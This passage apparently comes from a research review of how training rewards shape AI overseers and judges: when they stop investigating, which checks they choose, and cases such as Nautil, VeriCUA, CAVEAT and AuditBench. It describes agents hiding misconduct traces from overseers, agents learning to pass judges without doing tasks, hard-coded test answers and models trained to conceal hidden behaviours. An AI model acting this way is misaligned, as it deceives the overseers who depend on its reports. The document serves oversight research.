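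Their teacher would assign almost the same value to clearing at once and to checking here. With the same constants and the two-check plan, clearing at once has a value of $\log 0.95 = -0.051$, and starting to check has a value of −0.052 after the time discount. The teacher would therefore clear unread about half the time, and an overseer would get a reward of about −0.7 whether it cleared unread or checked. Basing the teacher's values for verdicts on the principal's losses would fix this. If a miss is as bad as ten false flags, the teacher would assign a higher value to checking.

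The puzzles are also simpler than a review in ways that affect the posterior. Most have few possible answers. The largest, Minesweeper, has up to 1.9 million arrangements of mines, and the trained agents did no better there than untrained ones. Observations are deterministic, so each one either rules out an answer or leaves it possible. An overseer's check can raise a false alarm, so both verdicts stay possible however many checks it makes. A line listing the possible answers would therefore never change, so it would have to state a probability instead.

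No one in these simulated worlds hides evidence, either. The posterior probability of misconduct depends on how often each result occurs when there is misconduct, and a dishonest agent can change how often that happens. In the running example, a check of an agent that has cheated comes back clean 20% of the time, so a clean result lowers the probability of misconduct from 5% to 1.2%. If agents learn to hide their traces so well that 80% of these checks come back clean, a clean result lowers the probability only to 4.5%. A teacher that still used the 20% figure would reward the overseer for stopping with unjustified confidence.

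To compute a posterior for real reviews, a principal would need a list of the kinds of misconduct that might occur, a base rate for each, and the probability of every combination of results under each kind. The main obstacle is the combinations, because ten yes-or-no checks can produce 1,024 of them, and the principal can't just multiply the checks' separate reliabilities when checks of the same log overlap.

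An approximate posterior may be good enough. A developer could plant known violations in copies of clean runs, have overseers investigate them in many ways, and train a separate model to predict from the partial record whether the run contains a violation. The model's prediction would serve as the posterior. Two overseers that had seen the same evidence and given the same verdict would then get the same reward, even if only one was right. Sin and colleagues have not tried tasks where the posterior must be learned, but they name them as a next step. The predictor would be reliable only for the kinds of misconduct the developer thought to plant, and an overseer trained against it might learn to collect whatever evidence makes the predictor confident.

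RoboQuest suggests a cruder substitute, a list of evidence the overseer must have seen before it may clear a run, such as the full edit history and proof that the test log came from a real test run. Such a list needs no probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the overseer understood what it saw, and an agent that knows the list can hide its misconduct in places the list doesn't cover.

The most encouraging result for oversight is that the habit of waiting for evidence carried over from the training puzzles to RoboQuest, where nobody could compute a posterior. A developer might therefore train an overseer in simulations to decide when to stop investigating, then use it in real reviews. But an early guess usually fails in RoboQuest, as it does in the training puzzles. Nobody has yet tested whether the habit survives in work where a verdict of "clear" is nearly always right, even if the overseer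 hasn't read the evidence.

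## Training judges and investigators on their verdicts

Outside a simulation, no program can calculate how much evidence a verdict needs, but a developer can often find out whether the verdict was right. Several recent projects have used cases with known verdicts to train models that gather their own evidence. Two of them, Nautil and VeriCUA, also measured how training affected the models' investigations, so they are the most relevant to whether overseers will investigate enough.

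### Investigations that may stay open

Bi and colleagues built Nautil, a collection of 731 cases, from accident and incident files. Official reports on transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects supplied 412 cases, and the other 319 come from unusual behaviour in a company's servers. The investigator receives a question, a short brief, an opening record of about four items, and an index that lists everything else under neutral titles. In each turn it notes its current hypotheses, names the next check that could distinguish between them, and requests up to 12 items. It finishes by either closing the case with a cause and citations or leaving it open and stating what is missing.

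A report case should be closed if the official investigation determined the cause, and left open otherwise. The server incidents have no official findings, so their labels came from GPT-6 Sol, a large model that also wrote the training examples. When GPT-6 Sol reinvestigated the 39 server test cases it had labelled "closed", this time under test conditions, it closed only 5. The main results therefore use 64 test cases from official reports, of which 23 should be closed and 41 left open.

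Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, first learned to imitate 545 investigations that GPT-6 Sol had written with access to the official analysis. It then practised on the cases itself using GRPO, with a reward of +1 for the right decision and −1 for a wrong one or none. Format penalties subtracted a further 0.25 for a conclusion without citations, 0.5 for citing items the model had not read, and 2 for ending without a decision. Each turn beyond six subtracted another 0.1.

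### Three tests of an investigator

Accuracy alone is not very informative on these cases, because accident boards usually determine a cause, while the aviation and vehicle-defect files mostly end without one. A rule based only on the source of a case, with no use of the evidence, reaches a balanced accuracy of 83.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of closable cases that the investigator closes and the share of undetermined cases that it leaves open. The first test therefore also measures balanced accuracy within each source, where the rule scores exactly 50%.

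The second test, the removal test, checks whether an investigator's decisions depend on the evidence. It uses two versions of each case file. The stripped file lacks every item that GPT-6 Sol cited when it closed the case, and the control file lacks the same number of items that GPT-6 Sol never cited. An investigator that relies on the cited items should close the control file and leave the stripped one open. Both files come from the same case and have the same length, so neither the choice of case nor a shortage of evidence can explain a difference between the decisions. The untrained model closed 92.8% of the control files and 87.0% of the stripped ones, so its decisions hardly depended on the cited items.

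In the third test, a judge model compares the final answer with the official findings. It checks whether the cause is right, whether the answer presents a suspicion as established fact, and whether it addresses alternative explanations. If the case stays open, the judge also checks whether the investigator named specific missing evidence and whether that evidence is absent from the file.

### What the reward for closing changed

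| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | After the reward for closing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 49.9% | 69.2% | 83.3% |
| Closable cases closed | 81.2% | 44.9% | 81.2% |
| Undetermined cases left open | 18.7% | 93.5% | 85.4% |
| Balanced accuracy within sources | 48.2% | 60.4% | 74.1% |
| Turns per case | 5.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Control files closed | 92.8% | 52.2% | 76.8% |
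| Stripped files closed | 87.0% | 26.1% | 60.9% |
| Answers that address alternatives | 19% | 38% | 17% |
| Cause right and not overstated | 3% | 43% | 36% |

The model closed almost every case before imitation training and was too cautious after it. Training with the reward then corrected the caution, and the model closed far more of the closable cases but only somewhat more of the undetermined ones. Overall, it only matched the rule that uses no evidence. The rise within sources, from 60.4% to 74.1%, is better evidence that the model learned to tell cases apart by their content.

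Investigations also became shorter, but the penalties used in training favoured short investigations. Bi and colleagues had adjusted these penalties only so that they could not favour closing a case over leaving it open. When all eight attempts at a case reach the right decision, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, which makes the pressure to keep investigations short stronger than a deduction of 0.1 suggests.

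The average was already below six turns, so the penalty applied only to the longer investigations. Some of the fall occurred because training eliminated runs that ended without a decision, which had been 5.2% of runs after imitation. Even if all of them had used the full 15 turns, the rest would have averaged about 5.0, so the completed investigations apparently became shorter too. The model didn't necessarily read less, since a turn can request one item or twelve.

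### Closing without the grounds

Removing the grounds for closing a file lowered the closure rate by 26.1 points after imitation training, but by only 15.9 points after reward training. Reward training raised the closure rate by about 25 points on the control files and by about 35 points on the stripped files, where closing was least justified.

This test has 23 cases, so the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect runs from 8.7 to 43.5 points after imitation and from 1.4 to 30.4 after the reward. The estimated change of 10.1 points has an interval from −10.1 to +29.0, so there may have been no change. When the server cases are added, for a total of 62 files, the effect fell from 16.7 to 9.1 points, and the interval again includes zero. In the 20 files where the removed evidence does not seem to appear elsewhere, the effect fell from 23.3 to 5.0 points, and the interval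 just reaches zero.

There is also an innocent explanation. The "grounds" are the items that GPT-6 Sol cited, and the first stage taught the model to investigate as GPT-6 Sol did. Practice on its own attempts may have led the model to other evidence for the same conclusion, and closing a stripped file on that evidence would be justified.

The written answers are stronger evidence of less careful work. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found that the share of answers addressing alternatives fell from 30% to 14%, and the interval for this change excludes zero. After imitation, the evidence that the model called missing was absent from the file in 80% of its open verdicts, compared with 54% after the reward. An overseer that reports a log as missing when it is in the workspace has also stopped investigating too early, although its verdict may look cautious.

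The 20 longest files add a further sign. When the reward-trained model chose its own evidence, it closed 93% of the closable cases. When it received the whole file at once, it closed 61%, but its stated cause matched the official one about twice as often. Reading more thus made it both better informed and less willing to close. Because 18 of these 20 cases should close, a reward for the right decision would have favoured the less informed behaviour. (The two conditions also used different prompts.)

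The training cases came with their grounds intact, so the reward did not discourage closing a stripped file. Bi and colleagues started one run that included stripped files, but stopped it after 28 steps and only screened the result. Their imitation experiments show that higher accuracy does not always mean greater dependence on evidence, even without reinforcement learning. A model trained on the same investigations without a running list of hypotheses reached 76.3% balanced accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the model with the list, but removing the grounds lowered its closure rate by only 8.7 points. The loss of evidence dependence is clear across all 62 files.

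The accuracy gain comes from a single run, and the set used to choose the final version included 22 of the 64 test cases. On the other 42, balanced accuracy rose from 68.6% to 86.4%, but the source rule scores 98.3% on those same cases. Accident-board cases are the only source with a reasonable number of both kinds, and the gain there was 8.5 points, with an interval that includes zero.

These conditions also favoured checking. Half the practice cases from each source were closable and half were undetermined, so a decision made without reading had an even chance of being right. An accuracy reward gives the strongest incentive for a single check at that mix. If rewarding the decision makes verdicts depend less on the evidence even there, an overseer has less protection against this in routine work, where one verdict is right 95% of the time.

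### When the reward includes judged quality

Before settling on the simpler reward, Bi and colleagues tried to prevent careless closure by rewarding good conclusions as well as right decisions. A judge model scored each answer on the checklist, giving a quality $q$ between 0 and 1, and $2q-1$ was added to the reward. For open cases, half of this bonus depended on how well the answer described the missing evidence.

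After ten steps, the investigator closed only 17.4% of the closable cases, and its balanced accuracy was 56.7%. Its answers nevertheless looked better. The share that overstated the evidence fell from 35% to 19%, and the average checklist score was the highest of any trained version. The investigator had learned to score well with the judge by seldom reaching a conclusion.

This can happen because the right decision earns 2 more than the wrong one, and the quality bonus also spans 2. A wrong decision with a perfect write-up therefore earns $-1+1=0$, the same as a right decision with the worst write-up. Bi and colleagues suggest another reason. If all eight attempts wrongly leave a case open, a reward for the decision alone gives them the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. With the quality bonus, their scores still differ, so GRPO reinforces the best-written one.

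Counting quality only when the decision was right prevented the collapse. Balanced accuracy then reached 73.0%. Removing the grounds lowered the closure rate by 20.3 points, a drop between those for imitation and for the plain reward. An earlier design rewarded the model for covering the relevant evidence and revising its hypotheses well, but accuracy had not changed after 17 steps, and the judge of the revisions was giving higher scores to models that did not revise.

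For an overseer, leaving a case open is like passing it to a human. A quality score that favours cautious prose could produce an overseer that passes nearly every case to a human, which would defeat its purpose at 100,000 reviews a day.

### A judge that can inspect the computer

Nautil's investigator reads a fixed file about a past event. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an AI judge to review an agent's work on the computer where the agent did it. The agent carries out a task, such as adding notes to every slide of a presentation. The judge sees the task, the list of actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five criteria for success and marks each as met, violated or unresolved.

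If something is unresolved, the judge can send a request to a second model, the probe, which operates the same computer and reports what it finds. The judge can do this twice, and the probe has up to 15 steps each time. Only the judge is trained, so any change in the results comes from what it asks and when it stops. In the slides task, one slide without notes is enough to prove failure. The trained judge asked the probe to find such a slide. GPT-5.4, a much larger model without this training, asked for a comparison of every slide and used up its requests without reaching a verdict.

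Wang and colleagues argue against rewarding the judge only for correct verdicts. A correct verdict would then earn the same reward with or without a probe, so the reward would not show whether the probe was needed. GRPO can sometimes reveal this by comparing several attempts at the same case. Their judge gets only one attempt, because probing changes the computer and rerunning the agent may leave it in a different state. Their reward therefore depends on both the verdict and the use of the probe.

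| Verdict | Without a probe | With a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

They did not report a run that rewarded only correctness, so their case against that reward is an argument rather than an experimental result. It applies mainly to wasted probes, because a correctness reward would still reinforce useful ones.

### When a probe is worthwhile

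The schedule implies an exact stopping rule. Suppose the judge is right with probability $a_0$ if it rules from the screenshots and $a_1$ if it probes first. Its expected reward is $1.7a_0-0.7$ without a probe and $a_1-0.3$ with one, so probing is better when

$$a_1 > 1.7a_0-0.4.$$

If a probe always reveals the truth, it raises the expected reward only when $a_0$ is below 82%. A judge that is 85% sure therefore has a higher expected reward if it doesn't probe, even though a probe would settle the matter. A probe that reveals nothing, so that $a_1=a_0$, still raises the expected reward in the narrow range where $a_0$ is below 57%, because a wrong verdict loses less after a probe. Wang and colleagues write that the schedule favours probing exactly when a verdict from screenshots is likely to be wrong, but with a good probe it also favours probing for many verdicts that are probably right.

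The training method standardises rewards across a batch of different cases, whereas GRPO standardises them within a single case. The 0.3 difference between right verdicts with and without a probe therefore stays small beside the 1.7 difference between right and wrong verdicts without a probe, and an easy case cannot magnify it.

### What VeriCUA learned

On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, a 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the programmed grader on 73.7% of runs before training. Training it to imitate about 1,270 successful verdicts by a larger model raised agreement to 79.4%, and training with the reward raised it to 82.0%. Imitation improved verdicts of every kind, while the reward mainly improved verdicts for which the judge had used the probe.

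GPT-5.4 reached 81.9% on the same tasks with instructions alone, so the trained judge was no more accurate there. When given two worked examples, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4% and used more probe tokens than the trained judge, which used 57% fewer. The trained judge scored higher than GPT-5.4 on tasks it had never practised, with 77.5% against 66.3% on phone tasks and 62.8% against 58.5% on web tasks, though each test had only 100 runs. Training had improved the small judge by only 1.3 points on the web tasks.

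The judge also directed its probes better. In 33 cases where the screenshots left out the deciding fact, 62% of the probe's actions went towards relevant evidence, compared with 48% when GPT-5.4 gave the requests. Aimless scrolling and waiting fell from 16% to 6%. In one case, the judge had to verify that the agent had switched off a feature called Presenter Console. The judge named the menu that contained the setting, and the probe got there in two steps. When a request named only the setting, the probe took nine steps and didn't find the answer.

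This result is encouraging because, in earlier simulations, training with the exact posterior made agents stop later but didn't help them choose better checks. But the comparison is between a trained small model and an untrained large one, and the small model may have learned to make better requests through imitation.

Wang and colleagues then used the judge's verdicts to train a computer-using agent. The trained judge agreed with the programmed grader on 81.4% of the agent's runs, compared with 77.8% for an untrained judge. It asked for a probe in 4.3% of runs, down from 5.7% for the untrained judge. Part of the drop came from the trained judge making better requests, since only 3.2% of its requests never reached the probe, compared with 16.6% of the untrained judge's.

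Both judges ruled from the screenshots in about 95% of runs, even though the trained one was wrong in nearly a fifth of its runs. The reward gives such a judge little incentive to probe. If it is right 81.4% of the time and can't tell which of its verdicts are doubtful, it earns an average of 0.68 by ruling at once and 0.70 by using a perfect probe, and any flaw in the probe would remove that difference.

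Most of the trained judge's remaining errors were probably failed tasks that it passed, the kind of error an overseer most needs to avoid. It wrongly failed at most 4.6% of runs and left 0.4% unresolved, so wrong passes must account for at least 13 of its 18.6 percentage points of disagreement. The reward treats wrong passes and wrong fails alike and gives the judge no reason to investigate more before passing a run than before failing one.

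The share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts still rose, from 43.9% to 47.1% with the trained judge and to 45.7% with the untrained one. So small differences in verdict quality can matter in training, but this experiment can't show how much of the gain came from more probing and how much from better reading.

### Limits and prices on tool use

In *VeriCUA*, the judge loses a fixed amount for its first probe and nothing more for a second. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a harsher rule. Its system, TIR-Judge, scores or ranks answers from language models and can write and run Python code to check them, for example to count the letters in a text. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1 only if the code runs without errors, the judge makes at most three calls, and the output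 follows the required format. If any of these conditions fails, a correct verdict gets 0.1. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, any use of code breaks the format rule.

The fourth call is therefore almost never worthwhile, however uncertain the judge is. The rule about errors also discourages the first call if the judge writes poor code. Suppose a call raises the chance of a right verdict from 70% to 90% but fails with probability $e$, and the judge still reaches the right verdict 90% of the time after a failure. Its expected reward with the call is $0.9(1-0.9e)$, which falls below 0.70 once $e$ exceeds about 25%. The untrained model's syntax error rate was about 5%, well below this limit, and training reduced it to 1.2%.

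Without training, access to code barely improved accuracy. On a set of paired answers with known solutions, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model was right 65.5% of the time without code and 65.7% with it. After reinforcement learning with code, it was right 75.7% of the time. When Xu and colleagues trained on the same data with code switched off, the judges did worse on reasoning and on verifiable instructions but slightly better on chat and safety. Training can thus make a tool useful to a judge that could not use it well before, at least where a short program can settle the question.

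The way this method selects examples could teach an overseer to skip checks. Between rounds of reinforcement learning, the judge tries each question four times and then imitates one of its successful attempts, preferably the shortest or the one with the fewest calls. With only two possible answers, a guess made without running any code is right half the time, and it would then be chosen over a careful check. In a review where 5% of cases involve misconduct, a "clear" without any checks would be right 95% of the time, so it would nearly always be the example to imitate.

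*FACT* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest comparison of a correctness reward with and without a penalty for checks. Its agent decides whether an image is real or AI-generated. It can consult five existing detectors and eight simple measurements, such as noise and compression statistics, each with its own penalty. After imitation training, the agent was trained with GRPO, receiving +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The table shows results on 900 images, half of them from generators not seen in training, as the other parts of the reward are added one by one.

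| Reward | Accuracy | Average tool cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict only | 81.78% | 1.53 |
| Also penalises malformed answers | 82.00% | 1.57 |
| Also penalises invalid tool calls | 82.56% | 1.55 |
| Also penalises tool cost | 82.44% | 1.38 |

The penalty for using tools reduced their use by 11%, and the agent judged one fewer image correctly. One unit of tool use lowered the reward by 0.01, while a wrong verdict lowered it by 2. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why such a small penalty had a visible effect. The penalty was introduced after the agent had learned to investigate by imitation, and it did no measurable harm, unlike the fixed search penalties that damaged some question-answering agents.

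Reinforcement learning contributed little to accuracy in any version. Before it, the agent scored 81.89%, which is one more correct image than it got after training that rewarded only right verdicts. The agent could answer "uncertain" for a reward of 0, but that option is nearly useless with two possible verdicts, because guessing the likelier one with confidence $q \geq 1/2$ earns $2q-1$ on average, which is never below 0.

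Investigation mattered a lot in this task. When GPT-5.1 looked at the same images without tools, it was right 50.8% of the time, no better than a coin toss. An agent that skipped its tools would have lost far more reward through wrong verdicts than it saved by avoiding the penalty for tool use, so a small penalty could only remove the least useful calls. Chen and colleagues therefore show that a modest penalty is safe when guessing fails, whereas an overseer doing routine review can do well by guessing.

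### A judge trained by imitation

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, also built a judge for computer-using agents. The judge first turns the screenshots into a written timeline. It can then pick a screenshot and ask a focused question about it, for up to eight rounds, before ruling on the whole run and on each step. The judge was trained only to imitate larger models, so the results don't show how a verdict reward affects effort, but they do help to estimate how useful these checks are.

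In a version built from two large models, adding these questions to the timeline raised the F1 score for identifying successful runs from 72.6 to 74.9 and for finding faulty steps from 38.7 to 45.7. (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale to 100.) A reward for the overall verdict would reflect the 2.3-point gain for runs but miss most of the 7.0-point gain for steps. As the theory of rational inattention predicts, an overseer trained on such a reward has little reason to find out where the misconduct happened.

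Wan and colleagues also found that extra evidence can mislead a judge. They gave another judge the one screenshot that decided each case, then added more screenshots from the same run. Its F1 score fell from 68 to 61, and it became more inclined to accept the run. Adding images of pure noise of the same length did not have this effect. Training such a judge on its verdicts could reasonably discourage it from reading the whole record, although a more selective search would be a better remedy.

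Finally, they trained agents against several frozen judges and compared the judges' verdicts with those of a programmed grader. With CUAJudge, an existing judge that reads many screenshots at once, the share of runs that passed rose by 30.1 points according to the judge but only 5.1 according to the grader. With SeekJudge, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5 points. An agent can thus learn to pass its judge without doing the task. A fixed set of cases, like those in Nautil, cannot show whether a judge's way of investigating would still work once agents are trained against it.

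### How far these judges can stand in for an overseer

None of these five systems learned to catch AI misconduct from verdicts alone. VeriCUA's judge does the most similar work, since it reviews an agent's run and can inspect what the agent left behind. Nautil's measurements are more informative because they test whether a decision depends on its grounds. Together they can stand in for an overseer that often sees cases deserving each verdict and reviews agents that aren't deliberately hiding anything.

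The largest difference is that problems are rarer in the running case. There, VeriCUA's reward would give an overseer that clears every review unread an average of $0.95-0.05\times0.7=0.915$, while an overseer that probed every time and was always right would earn 0.7. Perfect investigation would earn more only if the deduction for probing before a right verdict fell from 0.3 to below 0.085. A reward schedule that produces sensible habits on computer tasks, which agents often fail, would therefore eliminate checking in routine review.

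The other difference is that an agent may conceal evidence. When maintenance records are missing from an accident file, the cause is usually bad luck, and an investigator can reasonably treat their absence as neutral. An agent that deletes a log has a reason to do so, so an overseer should respond to missing evidence by investigating further or flagging it. A habit of leaving the case open might therefore not transfer.

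Nautil's removal test could be adapted to overseers. For a flagged run, a developer would delete the traces that led to the flag, such as the record of an edited test, and delete as many unrelated items in a control version. A "clear" verdict is based on finding nothing, so the developer could instead plant a trace of misconduct in a clean run, where a thorough overseer would read it, and measure how often the verdict changes. Repeating both tests on copies of one overseer trained at misconduct base rates of 50% and 5%, each with and without a small penalty for checks, would separate the effect of rare misconduct from that of the penalty.

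## Tests of finished models for early stopping and searching for show

Most of the training experiments used small models, but a developer who needs an overseer today would probably start from a large finished one. Tests of finished models can show when they stop investigating, which checks they choose, and whether the results affect their verdicts. These tests can't establish that a given reward caused those habits, because AI companies combine many kinds of training and publish few details, and outsiders can't compare a finished model with a copy trained on a different reward.

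How thoroughly a model investigates can also depend on its harness, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran five models in two harnesses each. On the same 570 tasks, GLM-5.2 completed the required investigation 38.8% of the time in one harness and 29.8% in the other.

### Fifty searches that ended on page one

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated online shops. An agent is asked to buy a product, such as the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements. Exactly one product meets every requirement and is best on every stated preference. Each task has two versions with the same products and prices, but in one the shop steers buyers in eight common ways, including sponsored listings, biased ranking and costs that appear late in the purchase.

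Across 52 tasks, agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% of the time in the steering shops. The strongest agent, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. More reasoning helped when the catalogue was small. On 20 general-retail tasks with about 70 products each, Sol's success rate in the steering shops rose from 51.7% at low effort to 90.0% at high effort.

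Li and colleagues then gave the high-effort version five tasks with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. It succeeded in 90% of the neutral runs. In the steering shop it failed all 50 runs, each time stopping on page 1 and buying a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best. Stopping after a few acceptable options is sensible when results are in a neutral order, but here the shop controlled the order.

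Prominence also changed how agents judged what they saw. When the experimenters moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top, the agent looked at it in 60 of 60 runs instead of 45, and bought it in 48 instead of 0.

Asking for more effort helped only a little. The next table compares two remedies with the standard setup in the steering shops. One adds instructions to search broadly and verify before buying. The other makes the agent write down the user's criteria before it starts, and offers it a tool for justifying, with evidence, that its search is complete.

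| Setup | GPT-5.6 Terra, about 70 products | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2,112 products |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 0% |
| Extra instructions | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| Written criteria and verification tool | 66.7% | 80.0% |

The instructions nearly doubled the number of steps, and the second remedy raised it only slightly more, to 2.3 times the standard number. Most of the difference in success therefore came from how the agents used the extra steps. On the large catalogue, agents succeeded in 66.7% of runs with the verification tool alone and 6.7% with the written criteria alone. The samples were small, with 15 runs per setup on the large catalogue.

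An overseer faces a similar problem, because the agent under review writes the report that the overseer reads first. If the agent undid an edit to a test file, the trace may be deep in the workspace history, the equivalent of page 88. A dishonest agent might also falsify its report, while the shops never falsified a price or a product's features. The overseer's task is easier in one respect, because a single piece of proof can settle a verdict, while a buyer has to compare every option.

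### Answering when information is missing

Premature closure is also a recognised source of error in medical diagnosis. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models for it in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. They took 990 medical exam questions from MedQA and AfriMed-QA, removed the right answer from half of them, and allowed the models to abstain. They also asked the models 861 realistic health questions and 191 that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers. On these health questions, premature closure meant giving specific guidance when the model should have asked for information, expressed doubt, referred the patient or refused.

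The table shows premature closure rates before and after the experimenters added a prompt encouraging caution. Results on AfriMed-QA were close to those on MedQA.

| Model | MedQA, right answer removed | Health questions | Provocative questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
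| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The prompt reduced premature closure in every model but never eliminated it. Grok 3 improved most on the exam questions but became less accurate on those that still had a right answer. For the other four models, accuracy on those questions fell by only about one point.

The three columns measure somewhat different things. The first may partly reflect a habit of picking the best option on offer, since exams nearly always include a right answer. The last partly measures obedience. In one case, the user asked for discharge notes for a child with clear signs of appendicitis. The model had enough evidence, and its failure was complying with a dangerous request.

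The middle column matters most for oversight. When a question lacked necessary context, the models closed prematurely 81% of the time on average if it contained no sign of danger, and 19% of the time if the case looked urgent. An overseer with this habit would investigate a log that looked alarming but clear one that looked ordinary without investigating.

An accuracy reward would encourage the same pattern when misconduct is rare, but that doesn't show that the reward caused it. Handler and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more cues about urgency than about missing information. The models had no tools, so the study measures whether they flag a need for more evidence, not whether they would gather it.

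### The right outcome without the investigation

Lin and colleagues' experiments do include tools. Their agents handle simulated tasks in fields such as customer service and healthcare, and a program records which facts they establish before they act. In 175 of the 656 cases, the agent should do nothing, but only after investigating enough to establish why. The agents stopped before completing that investigation in 22 to 63% of runs on these cases, depending on the model and harness. Claude Opus 5, in the harness with the best overall score, stopped early in 34.9% of these runs and succeeded in 63.4%, so early stopping explains nearly all its failures. A reward based only on outcomes would count these early stops as successes.

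In another 131 cases, the agent was supposed to establish certain facts and then take one action. In 37 to 67% of the runs where agents attempted an action, they acted before the evidence was complete. Three of the model and harness combinations were at least 95% accurate on the same cases when they only had to judge a proposed action, but at most 52% accurate when they had to investigate and act. A developer who tests an overseer only on evidence that has already been gathered could therefore greatly overestimate how well it performs when it has to investigate.

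A thin search is especially risky when it finds nothing. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests models on questions that a complete source can answer with "no" but a partial source leaves open. It reports that, under plain instructions, all three models treated a partial source as proof of absence more often than they doubted a complete one. An overseer that made this mistake would clear an agent because an incomplete log contained no misconduct.

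### What a tool reveals and what the investigator finds

Some investigations fail even though the investigator keeps going. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's interests and passing off hard-coded test answers as complete solutions. Each behaviour appeared in four versions, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

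The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. The experimenters kept prompting it to continue until it had written 25,000 tokens, then asked for ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. They did 16 runs for every target and tool.

Three of the tools change how the target produces text. In text completion, the target continues a raw passage outside the chat format. In prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the target's answer. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. The experimenters also built a version of each tool in which a helper model wrote many varied inputs.

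| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The three text tools, with the investigator writing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool can reveal and what the investigator finds with it the "tool-to-agent gap". One of their three explanations is that investigators underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator could use plain text completion, it never did. When it prefilled the target's responses, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway.

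Tools can also distract investigators. Those that read the audit summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them. Half of the investigators with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which the others almost never raised. Investigators with summaries found a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, versus 60 of 64 without them. But the summaries helped investigators find another behaviour, deferring to mistaken users, in 41 runs instead of 17. The theory of rational inattention predicts this kind of trade-off when free advice redirects attention.

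An investigator may have the right evidence and still fail to form the right hypothesis. One model hard-coded test answers. A tool that reads internal activations pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for hard-coded answers. In another case, the summaries directly described a model's growing enthusiasm, and the investigators mistook it for flattery.

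Early stopping can't explain these failures, because the investigators had to keep working. They struggled to choose and interpret checks, a skill that training on exact posteriors also failed to improve. But Haiku had not trained on this task, and some judges rewarded for right answers did learn to use code that had not helped them before. The test also didn't require investigators to decide whether a model was clean, the most important decision in routine review, because every target had a hidden behaviour.

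### Testing whether a check affects the verdict

An investigator can also make plenty of checks that have no effect. To detect them, an experimenter can intervene in four ways:

- Force a verdict from a copy of the overseer immediately before and after a check.
- Keep the call in the record but withhold its result.
- Swap the result for a different one, such as a warning for a clean result.
- Remove the decisive evidence and let the overseer investigate again.

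In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3-VL-30B to answer before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The model answers questions about images, using tools for tasks such as reading text or detecting objects. Whether its answer was correct did not change after 78.3% of calls. The answer went from wrong to right after 11.8% and from right to wrong after 9.9%, so each call immediately raised accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. A small program that skipped unpromising calls cut calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02, with little effect on average accuracy in most settings.

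In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, that write code to process images. In one example, an agent had to say what a glove in a photograph was made of. Its code only reloaded the original picture, and a model without tools got the answer right at the first attempt.

To find out how often tools mattered, they compared each agent with two alternatives: the same agent with code forbidden, and a separate model trained on similar questions without tools. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one alternative. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. Counting a success by either alternative raises these percentages, but comparing DeepEyesV2 only with its code-forbidden version also shows little net benefit from tools. Among the problems on which DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it solved 9.3%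 that the code-forbidden version got wrong, and got 9.4% wrong that the code-forbidden version solved.

Guo and colleagues then tested the tool call and its result separately, blanking only the result in one condition and removing only the call, which is the agent's code, in the other. With the result blanked, DeepEyesV2's correctness matched its normal runs on 90.0% of questions about real-world images. The match fell to 82.8% with the call removed, and was 82.9% when tools were forbidden entirely. For DeepEyesV2, the call seemed to matter more than its result, but a record with a result and no call is unfamiliar and may have confused the agent. For Thyme, keeping the result preserved its behaviour slightly better than keeping the call.

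The results of the removal test are less bleak. In 43 cases, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable to three of their agents, which made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act. The evidence clearly influenced them, as it did the investigator in Nautil's removal test, but they still acted in about half of the runs without it. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record.

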